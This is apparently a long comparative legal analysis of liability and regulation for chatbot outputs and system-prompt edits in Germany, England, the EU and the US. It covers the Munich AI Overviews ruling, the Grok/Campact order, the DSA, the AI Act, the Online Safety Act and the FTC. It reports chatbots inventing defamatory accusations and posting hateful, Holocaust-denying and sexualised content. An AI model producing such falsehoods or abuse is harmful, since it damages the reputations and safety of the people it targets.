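A German court does not need to know why a chatbot made a false statement about someone to order the provider not to repeat it, because such an order does not depend on fault. An American plaintiff may need months of discovery to learn the reason. Damages usually do depend on fault in both countries. English defamation law mostly does not require fault, but it does require serious harm. For physical and psychological injuries, the European Union has new product liability rules that expressly cover software.

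### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to a search for the German online shop Verlagshaus24. An AI Overview then stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices, described how the supposed scam worked and advised readers what to do. A second search six days later gave a similar answer. Together, the two overviews claimed that the shop lured people into subscription traps, billed them after phone calls that never took place, demanded money they had already paid and changed names to avoid detection.

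Google's system had apparently confused the shop with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the shop or its owners. The publisher that runs the shop sued, along with a related publisher of books and magazines about technology and history. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims.

Google argued that it only showed other people's information, so it was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. The court held that the overviews were Google's own content because they had their own wording, structure and advice and, most importantly, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence the algorithms. That last reason applies at least as strongly to a provider that writes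 its chatbot's instructions.

Google relied on two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court held that a search engine need not check web pages before listing them, because people need search engines to use the internet and the operator has no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges replied that people can manage without AI Overviews, since the ordinary links would still be there, and that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anybody.

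The other decision, from 2013, made Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions, but generally only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond a suggestion because it answers a question instead of proposing one. They also thought a win for Google would leave a gap in protection, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

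The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that store information supplied by their users, as long as they either do not know it is illegal or remove it promptly once they find out. Like Section 230, this protection covers other people's information, and the court held that Google could not use it for its own information. The European protection is weaker than Section 230 in that national courts can order even an innocent host to stop an infringement.

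Google also argued that sensible users know to check what an AI tells them. The court accepted that they might know this, but held that a reader's chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It also observed that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In Walters, Judge Cason gave far more weight to warnings. However, the Munich court did not decide what effect a prominent warning beside the answer would have, because it found that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

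### Notice and the order

The publishers' lawyer complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

The court said that a provider's duty to check an overview might arise only after somebody complains, but it left that question open because the publishers had complained. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, so after a complaint the provider has to compare the answer with its sources.

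Google's system had stopped showing the disputed texts by the time of the hearing. The court still made the order because the claims might return and Google had not formally promised to pay a penalty if they did. A provider could face the same kind of order even if it rolls back a bad instruction within an hour.

The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, payable to the state rather than the publishers, or order the detention of Google's managers. Google must pay 80 per cent of the court costs and of the publishers' legal costs. The publishers lost on two of the statements they complained about. The first was that they worked with a debt collection agency. They had not disproved this, and the court thought the claim too mild to require Google to prove it. The second statement did not appear in either overview.

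This was an interim order from a trial-level court, so other German courts may disagree. Google said in June that it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false*). No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### When fault matters in Germany

The official German text from the regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG), LG München I (2026), states that this kind of liability does not depend on fault, a clause missing from the English translation. The publishers therefore did not need to know whether Google had tested the feature, changed it recently or ignored an engineer's warning.

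To get damages, claimants would have to show that Google acted intentionally or negligently, so the reason for a configuration change would matter. If an ordinary employee broke the rules, a German employer can avoid liability for that employee's wrong by proving that it selected and supervised him carefully, a defence that American employers lack. The employer may still be liable for poor organisation, such as letting one person edit the live prompt alone at night.

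Fault also matters if the provider breaches the order, because German courts fine only culpable breaches. If a later code update accidentally removed the provider's block on the prohibited claim, the court would ask whether the provider had taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The order therefore gives the provider a strong reason to test every later edit for that claim.

German law also makes it easier to establish that a statement is false. Because most of the claims about the publishers were damaging, Google had to prove them true. Google submitted critical customer reviews, but these were mostly about poor service, and anonymous reviews would not have proved fraud anyway.

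The court treated the opening remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or unreasonable. Google still lost on this point because the opinion rested on the false connection with other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. A provider that deliberately told its chatbot to favour a political view could argue that a person had chosen that opinion. That argument would not help if the chatbot supported the opinion with invented facts.

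### Grok's post about Campact

A Hamburg court had already issued a similar order against xAI. On 6 August 2025, a month after the "MechaHitler" posts, Grok gave a German user on X a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money. It said Campact, a campaign group, got a large share of its funds from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. It does not have charitable tax status, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

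In LG Hamburg (2025), dated 23 September, the court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim and ordered it to pay the costs. The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statement as its own by presenting it on an account it operated. If anything, users would trust the statement more because it came from an AI, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts. Marketing a chatbot as truthful can therefore weaken the argument that nobody takes it seriously.

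The court issued the order without a hearing, less than seven weeks after the post. xAI could have responded but submitted nothing about Campact's funding, so the order does not show how the court would have treated a developed defence. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court took the case because the post was in German, answered a German user and concerned a German association, not merely because people in Germany could use Grok. The court might not take a case from an American whom Grok defamed in English.

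### A prompt edit as evidence of control

The German ruling that deals most directly with instructions concerns a cosmetic surgery clinic. Its website chatbot falsely told a visitor that the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reports that on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making such claims, in a judgment that was not yet final.

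The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it on accurate texts. But after a consumer group complained, the clinic had added an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter to suppress the word. The judges treated the success of these changes as proof that the clinic could control what its chatbot told people. An American court could also admit the changes as evidence of control if the clinic disputed it.

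Two other decisions suggest limits on liability. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land. In June 2026, a Berlin court ruled for Google over AI texts that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the texts largely reflected the search results and linked a source for each statement, so the court saw no trade mark use by Google. The case concerned trade marks, not reputation, but it may help a provider whose chatbot accurately reports what a named source says.

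The rulings also allow that a user who provokes a falsehood may be responsible for it. In a 2025 copyright case, a Munich court held the companies running a language model responsible for its outputs in response to users' simple prompts, but accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provoked the output.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Anyone physically injured by a chatbot's output may have a claim under Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the EU's 1985 rules. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and treats the company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people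 are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under the older rules, a manufacturer could normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control includes changes the manufacturer makes or authorises. A provider that edits its own system prompt is therefore responsible for a defect the edit creates, even if the chatbot was safe at launch. The directive has no exception for accidental edits.

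A modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, alter an existing one or increase the risk. Shortening a chatbot's answers would rarely qualify, but turning a homework helper into an emotional companion might, even if the edit to its instructions is only two sentences long.

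The classification matters more when someone other than the provider changes the chatbot, because a provider that edits its own chatbot is responsible either way. Under the directive, a shop that substantially modifies another company's chatbot outside that company's control counts as a manufacturer. The shop might argue that the developer consented to the change by offering a box for instructions. But according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to adding a component merely by making it technically possible, and the developer could apply the same reasoning to instructions.

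The classification may also determine which rules apply to an older chatbot. A chatbot released before 9 December 2026 generally remains under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. But the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market when the modification happens, so a large enough edit could bring an old chatbot under the new rules.

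### Evidence and presumptions

European courts generally give plaintiffs much less access to an opponent's documents than American courts do, but the new directive narrows the gap. Once an injured person shows that the claim is plausible, the court must be able to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In a chatbot case, this could include the old and new prompts, the edit log and the test results.

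If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Unlike the American rule on lost records, this presumption does not require bad intent, so it poses a greater risk to providers that keep careless records.

The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Rerunning the same conversation with the old and new instructions would be a good way to do so.

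Manufacturers are still generally not liable if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control, although member states can remove this defence. A manufacturer that edited a chatbot's instructions to make it imitate hostile users would struggle to use the defence, because researchers have published reports of such failures since 2023.

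### Why a damaged reputation falls outside

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user who develops a diagnosed illness after receiving abusive messages from a chatbot might have a claim. Being upset is not enough. Under the preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

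If a chatbot falsely calls a schoolteacher a convicted fraudster, she therefore cannot use the directive to recover for her damaged reputation or lost salary. If the accusation makes her clinically depressed, she might claim for the illness and the earnings she loses because of it. The provider would argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product according to the preamble.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A woman who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the Ninth Circuit had ruled on the mushroom encyclopedia.

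A chatbot is software, however, which the directive expressly covers. The sensible distinction is between the lack of a safeguard users could expect, such as one against detailed suicide instructions, which looks like a defect in the software, and a single wrong sentence, such as a mistaken date in a biography, which looks like bad information. Many chatbot cases will fall between the two, and European courts will have to decide them without clear guidance from the directive.

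Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for this in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law consistently with it as far as they can. Britain has left the EU and still applies its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not clearly cover software supplied online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this area of law.

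The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for ordinary fault-based claims, might have helped the teacher more. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a provider's proven carelessness caused a harmful output. The teacher could have used that presumption to connect a careless edit to the falsehood. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement among governments and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs her claim.

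### A Walters-type claim in England

Mark Walters would probably have lost in England too, because the only known reader of the accusation against him did not believe it. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires that a statement has caused serious harm to the claimant's reputation or is likely to. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual effect and not only on how damaging the words sound. For a business, the harm must be serious financial loss.

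Other people could meet the requirement with evidence that Walters lacked, such as a cancelled booking. In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender.

A claimant who proves serious harm is in a stronger position in England than in America. The provider must prove that the statement was true or establish another defence, and the claimant does not have to show that it was false or that the provider was careless. OpenAI's evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, which helped it in Georgia, would therefore not defeat an English claim by itself.

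English law has a defence for statements on matters of public interest, but the publisher must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement served that interest. A chatbot provider would struggle to claim that belief about a sentence nobody had read. Another defence protects people who distribute a statement with reasonable care and no reason to suspect it is defamatory, but it excludes the statement's author, editor and commercial publisher. Website operators have a separate defence for what their users post, but it would not naturally cover what their own chatbot posts.

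The provider's best argument may be that it did not publish the statement. In 2009 Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher of a search snippet, because software had produced it without human input. Software also generates a chatbot's reply automatically, but the snippet consisted of words from other people's pages, whereas a chatbot composes its own and follows instructions that employees wrote. English courts do not appear to have decided whether a provider publishes its chatbot's replies, and a judge persuaded by the Munich reasoning could easily distinguish the 2009 case.

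A claimant normally has only a year to sue. If the provider is based abroad, she must also show that England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. People harmed by images may prefer other claims, as Jess Asato did when she sued xAI over privacy and data protection.

### The same falsehood in three countries

Suppose a provider deletes its chatbot's instruction to check accusations against a reliable source. The next day the chatbot writes in a public thread on X that a named schoolteacher went to prison for fraud. Several hundred people see the post, and her school suspends her without pay for a month.

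| | United States | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove whether the statement is true | Usually the teacher | The provider | The provider |
| Fault required for damages | At least negligence | At least negligence | None, but she must show serious harm |
| Court order before trial | Very unlikely | Available without fault | Rare if the provider says it can prove the statement true |
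| Legal costs | Each side normally pays its own | The loser generally pays | The loser generally pays |

The teacher could win damages in all three countries. In the United States and Germany, the deleted instruction would be good evidence of negligence. In England she would not need that evidence, because her suspension should be enough to show serious harm.

If the provider had tested the edit thoroughly and the falsehood appeared anyway, she would probably get no damages in the United States or Germany, but could still get them in England. This difference comes entirely from the rules on fault. Because of those rules, the countries would also differ if she were a senator. She would have to prove actual malice in the United States but not in Germany or England, although both expect politicians to tolerate harsh criticism.

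Even where the fault rules are the same, the German teacher might be better off because of the remedies available to her. She could get a court order while the post was still circulating, and the provider would risk a fine if its chatbot repeated the accusation. American courts treat most pretrial orders against speech as unconstitutional. But an American jury may award far more money, including punitive damages if the plaintiff proves actual malice. German courts do not award punitive damages.

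A European judgment may also be hard to enforce against an American provider. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or an American court would have found the defendant liable too. A judgment against an online service must also be consistent with Section 230. A large provider with offices, customers and bank accounts in Europe cannot safely ignore such a judgment, but a small one with no presence there might be able to.

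## What do platform and consumer regulators require when a chatbot is changed?

A regulator can penalise a provider for releasing a change without assessing its risks, even if nobody can prove an injury. Regulation can therefore cover outputs such as Grok's praise of Hitler, which caused outrage but probably gave no individual grounds to sue. The European Union and Britain require some services to assess risks before certain changes. The United States has no such general federal duty and relies mostly on consumer protection law that predates chatbots.

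### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Article 34 requires these services to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, functioning or use, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and people's wellbeing. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

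It is unclear whether Article 34 covers an edit to Grok's instructions, and no court appears to have decided the point. "Functions" most naturally means things that users can do, such as tagging Grok to edit a picture, and a new sentence in the system prompt gives them nothing new to do. But one sentence can change every reply Grok posts, and it would be odd if X had to assess a new button but not an instruction to imitate hostile users. X probably has the better argument that most edits are not new functions. That argument is much weaker for an edit that turns off a filter against sexual images, because users can then do something they couldn't do before.

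Winning that argument would not free X from the DSA, because the yearly assessment covers how the service functions and the duty to reduce risks applies all year. If X knows that careless edits can make Grok post illegal hatred, it needs measures against this, such as testing each edit. This matters most for accidental and unauthorised changes. A company cannot assess these in advance because it doesn't know about them, but its controls against them can still be inadequate.

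The same questions will soon arise for a chatbot that is not part of a social network. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the DSA on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) puts OpenAI's deadline for complying with the extra duties at the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts it in January 2027.

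### The Commission's case on Grok

The European Commission opened its first formal Digital Services Act case against X in December 2023. On 26 January 2026 it extended that case and opened a second one about Grok. The second case examines whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a report before deploying functions with a critical impact, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extended case covers X's planned switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The Commission could therefore give the first official answer on which changes to an AI system need an assessment beforehand.

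The Commission's announcement gives sexualised images as its example of illegal content. Its wording is broad enough to include illegal text, but the announcement does not mention the prompt edits of 2025.

X's risk reports may be the strongest evidence against it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle distinguishes three versions of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X might answer that Grok is a separate product, which is a reasonable argument for Grok's own website and app but a poor one for the account that replies to users in X's threads.

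The case was still pending on 3 December 2026, when the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. The findings indicate how it judges a risk assessment. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not assessing tactics that scammers had used repeatedly, and for apparently failing to learn from experience, since the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta can still reply before any final decision, and the maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. By the standard in these findings, a report on Grok written after July 2025 should discuss what happens when it is instructed to match the tone of a thread.

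### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest chatbot companies' recent models almost certainly exceed that threshold. Under Article 55, the maker of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches in August 2026.

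The duties continue after release, and the Act's preamble calls for measures throughout a model's life. But these duties concern the model, and a system prompt is part of the application around it. The Act also defines systemic risk in terms of a model's most advanced capabilities, which a chatbot doesn't need to repeat a slur. An edit that gave the model new tools for attacking computer systems would be much more relevant to the duties. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, but few edits to Grok's tone would be material enough to trigger the code's duty to reassess.

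A shop that writes instructions for another company's model takes on none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its maker only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, and editing a prompt involves no training.

Under the AI Act's preamble, a very large platform that has built a model into its service is presumed to meet the Act's matching duties if it follows the DSA's rules on risk, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The DSA is therefore the more important law for Grok's posts on X.

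A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to make people appear naked, took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions are better than vigorously enforcing existing ones.

### Britain's duty to reassess before a change

The British rule fits a configuration change better than either EU law does. Under section 9(4) of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service that lets users see each other's posts must carry out a new illegal content risk assessment before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". The change need not add a new function or have a critical impact. Under guidance from Ofcom, the regulator, an effect on a substantial proportion of users is one sign that a change is significant. An instruction that alters the tone of all Grok's public replies could easily qualify, but a change to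 table formatting would not.

The assessment covers only criminal content, such as threats, intimate images shared without consent and material that stirs up racial hatred. A false statement that a schoolteacher went to prison for fraud is normally a civil wrong in Britain, so the Act gives her little protection.

The section also applies to a "proposed" change, a word that fits a deliberate edit better than an accident. xAI proposed the code update of 7 July 2025 but says it did not intend the update to bring back old instructions. Ofcom could reply that the update itself was the change and that a suitable assessment would have examined its effect on the prompt.

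Grok's posts also may not count as users' content. The Act treats a bot as a user only if the service's provider does not control it, so X could argue that remarks nobody asked for, like those of May 2025 about South Africa, fall outside the rules. This argument is weaker when a user requested the output, because the Act counts what users generate with automated tools as user content.

The Act does not cover many private conversations with chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it may not cover every reply. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

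The government is trying to close this gap. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's rules to AI-generated content, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to do this, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The plan also covers image generators and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). Until ministers make new rules, an edit that makes a purely one-to-one chatbot more dangerous usually requires no assessment under the Online Safety Act.

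### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X about Grok's sexualised images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), one of Ofcom's questions was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. xAI had opened image editing to all X users less than two weeks before Ofcom's first contact, so it should be easy to establish when X did any assessment.

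By 14 October, Ofcom had found that some accounts could be used to view pornography on X without proof of age, and X had corrected the fault. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator then set aside the duties on children's access, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which would set out any breach and let X respond. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service.

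### Action over Grok's text

Most regulators became involved only after the image scandal, but a few acted over what Grok wrote. On 9 July 2025, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, a court in Ankara ordered a block on access to about 50 Grok posts that had insulted President Erdoğan and others. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. Because insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, the authorities did not have to show that xAI had been careless or that anything Grok said was false. The order is therefore evidence of how quickly a state can act, but it does not help establish what a careful provider should have prevented.

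A Polish minister said the same day that Poland would report Grok to the European Commission for abusive comments about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk.

In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the statement to an investigation of X opened that July. They searched X's Paris office in February 2026, by which time the investigation also covered sexualised images. Nobody has shown that a prompt edit caused the Auschwitz post. Even if an edit did cause it, prosecutors would still have to connect the crime to a person or company with the required state of mind. A regulator enforcing the DSA does not have to do this.

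In response to the images, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok and India sent X a formal notice, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

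Grok's hateful posts fit the definition of unfairness poorly because, under a 1980 policy statement, the FTC does not ordinarily treat emotional impact alone as substantial injury. The FTC would have a stronger case if an edit led a chatbot to give suicidal teenagers information about suicide methods, because the likely injury is physical.

A deception claim fits better when a provider has made promises about its changes. In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but the prompts it published did not include all the instructions it blamed for Grok's posts that July. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could make the same argument here without proving that any particular post injured anyone. xAI would answer that it had not promised the published record would be flawless and that few people chose Grok because of its review process. The second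 point is fairly persuasive, since a misleading statement is legally deceptive only if it matters to consumers' decisions.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, but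 records of how a company approved and tested its changes could show whether its public statements about safety were true.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years. Each later breach of the order can cost the company more than $50,000. A provider might therefore have to follow an agreed process for every prompt edit long after the original incident.

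American and European regulators may also make conflicting demands on a provider. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy the DSA or the Online Safety Act might be unfair or deceptive. A provider could reduce that risk by using separate instructions for European users, but it would then have to test two versions of each change.

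### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota regulates what an AI tool produces, not how its provider reviews changes. Its ban on nudification tools became law on 7 May 2026 and took effect on 1 August. xAI challenged the ban under the First Amendment on 27 July, but a federal trial judge refused to block it on 31 July and again on 4 September.

In the second ruling, the judge gave weight to xAI's delay of almost three months, which suggested that the company did not really fear irreparable harm. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the judge also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. An appeals court has since temporarily blocked the law, so its future depends largely on whether the First Amendment permits it.

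If a law bans a type of output, the state does not have to prove which edit made that output possible. But the ban regulates content directly, so it could be challenged on free speech grounds. A law that required providers to test and record their edits, whatever the subject, would probably be easier to defend in court, though it might not stop the images.

### Using a breach in a private suit

In many American states, a plaintiff can prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety law without a good excuse. Other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. The first rule, called negligence per se, applies only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. The English case of Gorris v. Scott (1874) illustrates this limit. A storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law, and their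 owner lost his claim because the pens were meant to prevent disease, not drowning.

The FTC's ban is a weak basis for negligence per se because it is so general and private individuals cannot sue under it directly. In cases over stolen data, a federal judge in Georgia allowed such a claim against the credit company Equifax in 2019, but other judges have rejected similar ones. Minnesota's ban is much more specific. If it survives, a woman whose picture an AI tool altered to make her look nude would be the kind of person it protects. Even if she proved carelessness, she might still have to overcome negligence law's limits on recovering for distress.

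An American court is unlikely to treat a breach of the DSA or the Online Safety Act as negligence per se, because those laws protect people in Europe and Britain. The documents those laws require could matter more than the breach. If a provider predicted in its risk assessment that a blunter chatbot would threaten people, an American plaintiff could use the assessment to show that the danger was foreseeable. A provider that did no assessment would have trouble claiming that it had considered the danger and reasonably judged it to be small.

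German law has a closer equivalent to negligence per se. Under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, anyone who culpably breaches a law intended to protect another person must compensate that person. Unlike the ordinary rule on negligence, this can cover purely financial loss. The section does not apply to laws that protect only the general public, and the DSA's reference to "systemic" risks suggests a public purpose. But German courts once took a similar view of EU rules on car emissions, and abandoned it in 2023 after the EU's Court of Justice held that those rules also protected individual buyers.

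Article 54 of the DSA also lets users of a service seek compensation for loss caused by a breach of the Act. A schoolteacher who has an X account could try to rely on it, but she would have to persuade the court that one false post resulted from a failure to manage systemic risk. If she does not use X, the article probably does not cover her. If the Commission rules against X over Grok, national courts cannot contradict that decision, so a claimant affected by the same failure would not have to prove the breach again.

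The Online Safety Act gives people no general right to damages, and English courts are reluctant to infer one where Parliament has left enforcement to a regulator. In the EU, a breach of a mandatory safety requirement can support a claim for physical or psychological injury under the new Product Liability Directive.

A claimant who relies on a missing assessment usually has to show that a proper one would have prevented the harm. This should be fairly easy to show for the image tool that xAI opened to everyone in December 2025. Campaign groups had complained about Grok Imagine that August, so any serious assessment would have covered requests to undress real people. It would be harder to show for the code update of July 2025, because an assessment based on what the engineers thought they were changing might have missed the old instructions.
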